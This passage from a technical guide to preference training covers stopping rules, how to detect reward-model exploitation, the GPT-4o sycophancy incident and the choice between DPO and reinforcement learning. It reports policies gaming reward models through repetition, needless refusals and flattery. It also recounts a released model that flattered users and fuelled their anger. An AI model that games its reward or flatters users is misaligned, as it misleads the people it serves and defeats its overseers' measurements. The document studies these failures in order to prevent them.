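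It is safer to compare the current checkpoint's answers directly with those of the best earlier one, on the same prompts. If the two checkpoints are equally good, the win rate over 500 comparisons has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A win rate below about 45% for the current checkpoint would therefore be hard to explain by chance, while 49% would be no reason to stop.

### Looking for outliers

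Evaluations take time and labels. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a warning sign that needs neither human labels nor a judge during the run. It relies on InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each prompt and answer into a short list of numbers. InfoRM is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest.

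The researchers found that answers exploiting the reward model tend to lie far from ordinary answers in this compressed representation. Their measure works in four steps:

1. Run answers from the starting model and from the current policy through InfoRM to get their representations.
2. Measure how far each of the policy's answers lies from the centre of the starting model's answers, allowing for how widely those answers vary in each direction.
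3. Calculate the probability that an answer from the starting model would lie at least that far out.
4. Report the share of the policy's answers for which this probability is below a threshold such as 1%.

The adjustment in the second step has a large effect. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An answer 5 units from the centre in the narrow direction is 5 standard deviations out, and fewer than one in 200,000 ordinary answers would be at least as unusual. In the wide direction, the same distance is only half a standard deviation, and 88% of ordinary answers would be at least as unusual.

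In training runs with a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used this rise to stop training early on Llama 2 7B. In GPT-4 evaluations, the resulting policy beat one trained to the end with the same reward model, both on general requests and on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. It also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty.

GPT-4 also labelled which answers exploited the reward model, based on heavy repetition, needless refusals and straying from the question. The evidence therefore covers fairly visible failures, and the measure might not distinguish a fluent answer that flatters the user or confidently states a falsehood from ordinary answers. It can also raise a false alarm when the policy has learned something useful that the starting model had not.

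Outliers in a standard reward model's representation did not reliably indicate that the policy was exploiting the reward model. A team that wants to use outliers to decide when to stop therefore has to train InfoRM, even if it uses a different reward model to train the policy.

| Rule within a run | What the team has to measure | How the rule can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | Only the step count | Ignores how this run is going |
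| KL limit | Probabilities of new answers under the policy and the reference model | The right limit varies with the scorer and method, and harmless changes count too |
| Plateau in the loss | Training loss | The loss can level off in good and bad runs alike |
| Consecutive falls in a held-out evaluation | Independent judgements of several checkpoints | Noise causes false alarms, and infrequent evaluation delays the stop |
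| Rising share of outliers | InfoRM representations of old and new answers | Misses bad answers that look ordinary and flags good ones that look new |

### Stopping between rounds

Fresh data lets training continue for longer before quality falls. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each round starts a new curve with the same *a* and *b*, and that the distances *d* add up. Splitting a total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds then raises the final quality by

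*b* × *d* × log *k*

In the earlier example for reinforcement learning, one round to *d* = 2.72 gives a quality of 1.36, while two rounds of half that distance give 2.30. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts unlimited improvement from ever smaller rounds. It also assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, which becomes less likely as the policy's answers get harder to tell apart. Gao and colleagues did not test it, so a team still has to measure each round's gain.

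One common rule is to stop training when **the gain from a round falls below a threshold**. People or an independent judge measure the gain by comparing the new policy's answers with the previous policy's. The team sets the threshold according to what another round would cost, but it must also be larger than the measurement error. If the new policy wins 52% of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the two policies may be equally good.

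The rule can also stop a method too early if it improves slowly at first, as iterative DPO did in the DP3O experiment. A team could require two disappointing rounds before stopping, and check that each round used enough data to show an effect.

Another rule is to stop when **too few new samples pass a filter**. *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has a model write new questions and answers from a small set of examples, filters them, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Training ends when fewer than 30% of the new samples pass, or after three or four rounds, depending on the task. The filter removes questions that closely resemble an example in the model's prompt or duplicate an earlier question, answers that merely repeat the question, and any question or answer of fewer than five words.

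This rule adds almost no work, since the team has to filter the data anyway. But the filter mostly checks whether samples are new, so a model could keep producing new questions with poor answers and never trigger the rule. A low pass rate can also just mean that the prompts have become repetitive, in which case new prompts would help more than stopping. Guo and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, but a similar rule for preference data could count the pairs in which a trusted judge prefers the same answer regardless of which is shown first. If few pairs pass, further labels from that judge would be mostly noise.

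A project may also stop because **its label budget has run out**, as RLTHF's cycles of human labelling do. The team only has to track its spending, but the amount spent doesn't show whether the policy has peaked. The money may run out while labels are still bringing large gains, or the team may keep spending after the gains have stopped. It is also easy to spend everything on training data and have nothing left to test whether the training worked, so the team should set aside the cost of the final test before the first round.

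The last rule is to compare **human-checked quality with length**. Suppose people prefer each round's answers to the original model's 58%, 61% and 61% of the time, while the average answer grows from 1,600 to 2,000 and then 2,600 characters. The third round has made answers 30% longer without making people like them more, so the team should keep the second round's model. AIPO's experiments, in which answers grew longer, show why an AI judge alone may miss this, since it could count the extra text as an improvement.

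This rule requires a few hundred human judgements per round, and a sample of that size can be too small to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points. Since some growth in length is legitimate, the team should track length separately for each type of request. It can track headings, stock phrases and expressions of agreement in the same way.

### When to stop revising an answer

Revision loops raise the same question on a smaller scale. A model that can improve an answer can keep revising it indefinitely, whether to produce training data or to give a user a better reply. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* with PIT, a model trained on preference pairs to improve an existing answer.

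They applied PIT five times to 1,000 conversations and 1,000 summaries. A reward model not used in training compared all the versions. The table gives the results as Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Version | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 921 | 900 |
| Revision 1 | 1033 | 1022 |
| Revision 2 | 1016 | 1049 |
| Revision 3 | 1018 | 1031 |
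| Revision 4 | 1036 | 985 |
| Revision 5 | 1025 | 1013 |

Almost all the improvement came from the first revision of a conversation or the first two revisions of a summary. The ranking of the later versions changed when the researchers shuffled the comparisons, so the small differences among them probably mean little. Similarly, the first revision in Constitutional AI removed most of the harm.

Wang and colleagues suggest stopping after a fixed time, when the latest improvement is marginal, or when the model returns the same answer again. The last rule needs no scorer, because a program can compare the two texts. But it works only if the model samples with little randomness, since otherwise it may keep rewording the answer indefinitely. An unchanged answer may also still be wrong, because it shows only that the model has stopped changing it.

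A team with a scorer can also stop when **the score falls** and keep the previous version. With the average scores in the table, this rule would have kept the second revision of the summaries, which was the best, and the first revision of the conversations, which was only 3 points behind the best. Scores for individual answers are noisier than these averages, so the rule will sometimes stop after one unlucky revision. The scorer should differ from the one that trained the reviser, because otherwise the score may keep rising as the revisions exploit the scorer's errors.

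### GPT-4o: good measurements and uneasy testers

Any rule based on an evaluation can miss a fault that the evaluation doesn't measure. A well-documented example is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

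The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can favour agreeable answers, much as annotators can favour answers that match their opinions.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

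The user trial provided less independent evidence than it seemed to, because OpenAI assessed it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in the reward. If training had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, that fault would have looked like a success in the trial.

OpenAI said it would start treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is not numerical, and would add tests for sycophancy. A smaller team can turn a tester's concern into a measurement. If testers say a model seems too eager to please, the team can write 200 questions, each in two versions that express opposite opinions, and count how often the old and new models agree with both. This takes a day or two, which is a short delay compared with withdrawing a released model. If nobody can define the complaint clearly enough to test it, someone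 still has to decide whether to release the model, and a good average score shouldn't automatically decide it.

### Why a reused evaluation wears out

An evaluation used to decide when to stop gradually becomes part of the training, because the team keeps whichever checkpoint happens to do well on it. This is true even though the scores never directly update the policy's parameters. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting is a special case of over-optimisation, in which the proxy is the score on a limited sample and the real aim is to do well on data outside that sample.

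Picking the best of many checkpoints can appear to show a clear gain even when nothing has improved. Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the starting model, so each has a true win rate of 50%. If the team tests each one with 500 fresh comparisons, each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 54% on average. If the team also tries five values of β and saves 20 checkpoints from each run, the highest of the 100 will average about 56%.

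Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this effect somewhat, because some of the luck is common to all of them. But people then read the failures, adjust the rubric or the training data to fix them, and rerun the evaluation on the same prompts. After enough cycles, the model does well on those prompts and on that judge's preferences, and the score becomes less and less informative about how the model handles requests the team hasn't seen.

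The remedy is to divide the prompts into three sets before training starts: one for training, one for deciding when to stop and which settings to use, and one for the final test. Near-duplicates must stay in the same set. All the prompts from one user should too, which is how OpenAI split its InstructGPT data. If a language model has rewritten a training prompt, the new version belongs in the training set.

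The final test should also use a different judge, preferably people, because testing on new prompts with the same judge can't reveal a bias the policy learned from it. With 1,000 human comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Collecting one label per comparison would cost about $2,200 at the earlier estimate of $2.20 per label for long answers.

Before using the final set, the team should write down which checkpoint it will test, what it will compare it with and what result would be good enough, then run the test once. If the model fails and the team uses the results to guide more training, the final set has become another stopping set, and the next candidate needs a new final set. A team that expects several attempts can prepare a few final sets at the start and keep them unused until needed. The team should also renew the stopping set, replacing perhaps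 a quarter of its prompts each round to keep some continuity. If the policy does much better on the old prompts than on equally hard new ones, the old prompts no longer measure progress reliably.

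## Choosing a method for a given project

Lambert writes that no book can give an exact recipe for a specific need, but published experiments show which choices have tended to matter most. A team can settle most of the others with a few hundred labels and some cheap training runs.

### Which choices have mattered most

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues varied four parts of preference learning in turn: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in reinforcement learning. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and measured its average score on 11 benchmarks, which was 56.8 before preference learning. The model is now old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest, but it covers all four parts under one setup.

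| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, using DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| Reward model with 13 billion to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| More maths and code prompts for PPO | 62.8 to 62.4 |

The dataset made by far the largest difference. Training on the worst one, a set of votes from the comparison site now called LMArena, left the model below its starting score. Its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1, and Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tended to prefer toxic answers. The best was UltraFeedback, whose labels are based on an AI judge's separate ratings of several qualities. Size mattered less, with datasets of 9,270 and 158,530 pairs giving average scores of 58.0 and 58.1. No dataset changed the score for factual knowledge by more than a point, so preference learning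 is a poor way to teach a model facts it lacks.

Across five datasets, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. Its largest gain was in code (2.9 points), but it lowered truthfulness by 2.5 points. A larger reward model mainly improved school maths, from 53% to 58%. Adding maths and code prompts didn't help overall, but training only on prompts from the maths benchmark's own training set raised the school maths score to 62%. Targeted prompts are therefore worth trying when a project has one narrow goal.

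### Three open recipes

The Allen Institute for AI, where Ivison and most of the team worked, has since published two complete recipes with their data and code. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) trains models from scratch, including a Think version that reasons at length and an Instruct version that answers directly. Both recipes use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

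| | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Wrote many of the prompts; chose the data mix | Wrote many of the prompts; tried out checkpoints by hand |
| AI judges | GPT-4o rated four answers per prompt on four qualities | GPT-4.1 judged some of the Instruct pairs; Qwen3 32B scored chat answers during reinforcement learning |
| Checkers | Maths answers and countable instructions, about 30,000 prompts | Maths, code and countable instructions |
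| Preference data | 271,409 pairs (8B model), 334,302 (70B) | About 200,000 prompts (Think), 260,000 (Instruct) |

Neither team collected human preference labels for its pairs. The Olmo 3 team didn't use an AI judge to compare the answers in many of its pairs either, because it used delta learning, which always labels the stronger model's answer as the preferred one.

Most of Tülu 3's gain after supervised fine-tuning came from DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 60.6 to 64.7 with DPO and then to 65.1 with reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3, the gains from the two stages were closer in size. A 7-billion-parameter Think model scored 70.1 before either stage, 72.7 with DPO alone, 71.9 with reinforcement learning alone and 74.1 with both, though each figure comes from a single evaluation run.

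Upgrading the judge made little difference. Lambert and colleagues labelled the same 10,000 prompts with five different judges, and the trained models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. Ettinger and colleagues updated both the judge and the models that wrote the answers, and the average went from 55.5 to 55.4. They suspect that nearly all the answers were now good, so the answers in each pair differed too little. Including answers from weak models and always rejecting the lowest-rated answer raised the average to 57.4. Delta learning alone reached 57.6, and combining its pairs with the judge-rated pairs reached 60.4.

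Training settings could matter more than the choice of algorithm. Lambert and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length. On the same data, its average score ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the settings, while the starting model scored 55.7. Scores also vary with the random seed. Supervised fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6 across seeds, so a one-point gain from a single run is weak evidence for any method.

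The best amount of data also varied, so it is worth testing several dataset sizes. Tülu 3's results improved with more unique prompts, but extra pairs for the same prompts added almost nothing. With Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, scores on general requests and logic puzzles peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition maths were still rising.

If DPO makes a model worse, the cause may be the training setup rather than the preferences. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 Think pairs, which were made without a person or AI judge comparing the answers. Its model is a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. At first, DPO left the model less accurate than supervised fine-tuning had, although the same recipe caused no such drop in an ordinary model. The developers then switched off two mechanisms that spread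 work evenly across the sub-networks, which they had set for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. After that, DPO made answers more helpful without harming reasoning.

Delta learning with one fixed pair of models can also fail. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), training on pairs written by Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B raised the average benchmark score by 1.6% in one test and lowered it by 3% in another. If the same two models write every pair, the policy can learn to tell them apart by superficial features of their writing. Using several strong and several weak models makes that harder.

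These results mostly come from one institute and from benchmarks of skills such as maths, code and following instructions. They are weaker evidence about tone, tact or a company's own rules, so a project that depends on those needs its own measurements.

### A procedure for choosing

**The choice of method depends partly on whether a program can verify the answers.** If it can, human taste matters less and the program's accuracy matters more. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes this as a shift from managing annotators' bias to certifying that the checker is correct and covers the task. For coding problems, Ettinger and colleagues ran each machine-written test on a sample solution. They deleted the tests it failed and kept a problem only if the solution had passed more than 80% of its tests.

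The model must also solve some of the problems already. Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt for their smaller Think model and removed prompts that it solved more than five times. Prompts that it never solves don't help either, because every answer gets the same reward. DPO on checked answers has a similar limit. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a study of formal reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DPO and one trained by imitation both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved only 25 more, and the imitation model alone solved 8 more. DPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

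A checker covers only part of what people want. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only on instructions that can be checked by counting, such as a required number of paragraphs, its general chat answers got worse. Mixing in chat prompts scored by an AI judge prevented this.

Two people should separately label the same set of about 300 answer pairs by hand. The prompts should come from the project, and the model the team plans to train should write both answers. If the labelers often disagree, the team should read the pairs they disagreed on and rewrite the instructions before paying for more labels.

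**Measure how well an AI judge agrees with each person.** Suppose the judge agrees with the first person on 80% of the 300 pairs. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) = 4.5 percentage points

so the true rate probably lies between about 75% and 85%. That figure means little until the team compares it with agreement between people. Suppose the two people agree with each other on 78% of pairs, and the judge agrees with the second person on 76%. The judge then matches the first person 2 points more often than the second person does. The margin of error on that difference is about 5.5 points, because the judge and the second person choose differently on 24% of the pairs. The judge is therefore about as good a substitute for the first person as a colleague would be, as far as 300 pairs can show.

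If the judge had matched the first person only 65% of the time, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance. The team should then look at what the judge gets wrong. If it picked the longer answer in 80 of the 105 disagreements, for example, it has a length bias that more AI labels won't remove. If the errors are scattered, people can label the doubtful pairs, which worked well in the *RLTHF* simulations.

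**A DPO baseline is worth running because it is cheap.** Lambert and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 pairs in 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs. That would cost $160 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, and a run on 20,000 pairs would cost about $12. A team can afford to try three learning rates with three dataset sizes, and to repeat the best run with another random seed.

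Human judges should compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's on held-out prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the trained model needs to win at least 55% of the time to show an improvement.

**Additions to the DPO baseline are best made one at a time.** If other models wrote most of the pairs, new answers from the model being trained are the natural first addition. A reward model is worth trying if it ranks held-out pairs clearly better than the DPO policy's implicit rewards do. Either addition should stay only if people prefer the new model to the DPO baseline, not just to the starting model, which the baseline already beats.

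In Lambert and colleagues' comparison, PPO used 14 times as much computing time as DPO (28 hours on two machines, against 4 hours on one) and had a slightly lower average score. This makes DPO the sensible place to start, but it doesn't rule out PPO, because they hadn't tuned the reward model and Ivison and colleagues did find a gain from PPO. Reinforcement learning with checkers can justify much more spending. Ettinger and colleagues continued one such run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at their price, and scores were still rising when they stopped.

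The three projects below are invented, and so are their budgets, apart from prices given earlier.

### A company with 200 hours of expert time

An insurer wants an assistant for its claims staff. Answers must stay under 200 words, cite the relevant policy clause, and never predict whether a claim will succeed. An expert needs five minutes to compare answers carefully.

| Task | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
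| Writing the rules, with examples | 10 | A rubric for the AI judge |
| Labelling 300 pairs twice | 50 | Agreement between experts, and with the judge |
| Labelling pairs the judge finds doubtful | 60 | 720 labels |
| Comparing models after each of two rounds | 40 | 240 comparisons per round |
| Final test | 40 | 480 comparisons |

A program can count words and confirm that a cited clause exists, but it can't tell whether the clause is the right one. The insurer should therefore use the program as a filter, so that an answer that breaks a rule it can check is never the chosen answer in a pair. An AI judge applies the rubric to 20,000 pairs, which costs $1,000 at $0.05 per label.

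Some preference pairs should teach a single rule. Lambert and colleagues made nearly 20,000 such pairs by having GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt, then using the answer to the altered prompt as the rejected answer. These pairs clearly improved instruction-following and barely affected the average score. The insurer can ask its model for one answer under all the house rules and another with one rule left out. An expert should check a sample, because an answer written without the rule may still follow it.

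The insurer trains its model with DPO rather than against a reward model, although it may use a reward model to find doubtful preference pairs. The model can use the rules to revise its drafts, but it doesn't grade them. The first round's model writes new answers for a second round only if experts prefer it to the original.

Training stops when a new model wins less than 56% of its 240 comparisons with the previous one, or after the second round. If the experts agree on only 60% of the first 300 pairs, the rules are probably unclear, and the 60 hours set aside for doubtful pairs should go to rewriting the rules and labelling a new sample instead.

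### A general assistant with many prompts and no annotators

A small developer has 200,000 user prompts, an 8-billion-parameter model and $15,000. Two staff members each label the first 300 pairs, which takes 15 hours per person at three minutes per pair. An AI judge then labels the rest.

Each round uses 60,000 pairs. Half are delta-learning pairs from several strong and several weak models, so they need no judge. For the other half, the judge compares answers from the current policy with answers from other models, including weak ones. Judging these 30,000 pairs costs $1,500 per round. In chat pairs, the chosen and rejected answers should differ in length by at most 100 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues used this filter for Olmo 3 Instruct. It lowered some benchmark scores after DPO, but staff almost always preferred the shorter answers, and the model did better after reinforcement learning.

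The developer trains with DPO for up to two rounds and doesn't use a reward model at first. A stronger outside judge is available, so there is little reason for the model to grade itself. In a later stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning on a mix of maths and code prompts, scored by checkers, and chat prompts, scored by the AI judge.

The developer still has to pay for human judgements to test whether the training works. At $2.20 each, 400 comparisons after each round and 1,000 for the final test cost about $4,000. The judge costs another $3,000, and generating answers and running DPO costs perhaps $1,700, for a total of $8,700. That leaves $6,300 for the checker stage.

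The developer stops after a round if people prefer the new model less than 55% of the time, or if answers get longer without people liking them more. If the win rate rises with the AI judge but stays flat with people, the policy is learning preferences specific to the judge, and the developer should return to the previous checkpoint and relabel with a different judge. If the first DPO run does worse than the starting model, the learning rate and other settings are the first things to check.

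### A safety behaviour where errors are rare and costly

A children's health service wants its assistant to send parents to emergency help whenever a child may have swallowed something poisonous. The assistant must not suggest home remedies such as making the child vomit. The service has $30,000, and poison-control nurses cost $60 an hour.

Average agreement with the nurses is a very poor measure of whether the AI judge catches dangerous answers. If 10 answers in 1,000 are dangerous, a judge that approves everything matches the nurses 99% of the time and catches none of the 10. The service should instead collect at least 100 answers that nurses have called dangerous and count how many the AI judge catches. A program that looks for the emergency number isn't enough either, because an answer can give the number and still recommend vomiting.

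Nurses therefore make the labels, and the AI judge only searches for additional suspicious answers to show them. Three nurses label each of 1,000 pairs, starting with the 300 used to measure agreement. This takes 250 hours and costs $15,000. The nurses discuss disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote, since the one nurse who objects may have noticed the danger. Pairs they disagree on stay in the dataset, because filtering them out would remove the hard cases. The model may draft safer versions of bad answers, but a nurse approves each one before it is used for training.

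The service uses DPO, mixes these pairs with ordinary ones and doesn't train a reward model. Before each round, testers look for new failures in the current policy. A policy that is already fairly safe produces few bad answers, so older or weaker models should supply some of the rejected answers.

The service stops training when a final test of 3,000 answers to new prompts about possible poisoning shows no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing would be about 5%. At two minutes per answer, nurses can read them all in 100 hours, for $6,000. Another $1,000 pays them to read answers to 500 harmless questions, such as one about a swallowed apple seed, to check that the assistant doesn't send everyone to hospital. The service also sets aside $7,000 for a second complete test in case the first fails, which leaves $1,000 for computing.

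One failure in the final test would change the decision. Nurses would look for its cause, and the service would resume training with new pairs covering that kind of failure, then run the unused test on the next candidate. If that candidate fails too, the service should stop relying on training alone and have a separate system pass suspected poisonings straight to a person. The service must also test the model again after any later training for other purposes. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's safety score, for example, fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during DPO and then to 85.5 during reinforcement learning, even though its overall average rose.

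### Conditions, options and warning signs

| Condition | Options it favours | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answers | Reinforcement learning with the checker, mixed with judged chat prompts | Correct answers fail the check; chat answers get worse |
| The AI judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another | AI labels, plus a random human sample each round | The judge's win rate rises and the human one doesn't |
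| The judge makes scattered mistakes | Human labels for doubtful pairs | People reject many labels that looked reliable |
| The judge has a consistent bias | New instructions, another judge or a statistical correction | Answers get longer or more alike in style |
| People disagree with one another | Clearer rules, or different settings for different users | Filters mostly remove one group's labels |
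| There are no labels, but strong and weak models are available | Delta learning with several models of each kind | The policy copies a model's habits without improving |
| The team has a fixed dataset and little computing time | DPO with several learning rates and dataset sizes | The trained model does worse than the starting model |
| Other models wrote most of the pairs | New answers from the current policy | One habit appears in nearly all the chosen answers |
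| A reward model ranks new pairs better than DPO's implicit rewards | Soft labels first, then reinforcement learning | The reward rises while people see no improvement |
| No available judge is better than the policy | Self-grading, tied to checkers or human labels | Most answers get top marks; answers become less varied |
| Errors are rare and costly | Expert labels, targeted tests and a safeguard outside the model | The average score rises while targeted failures continue |
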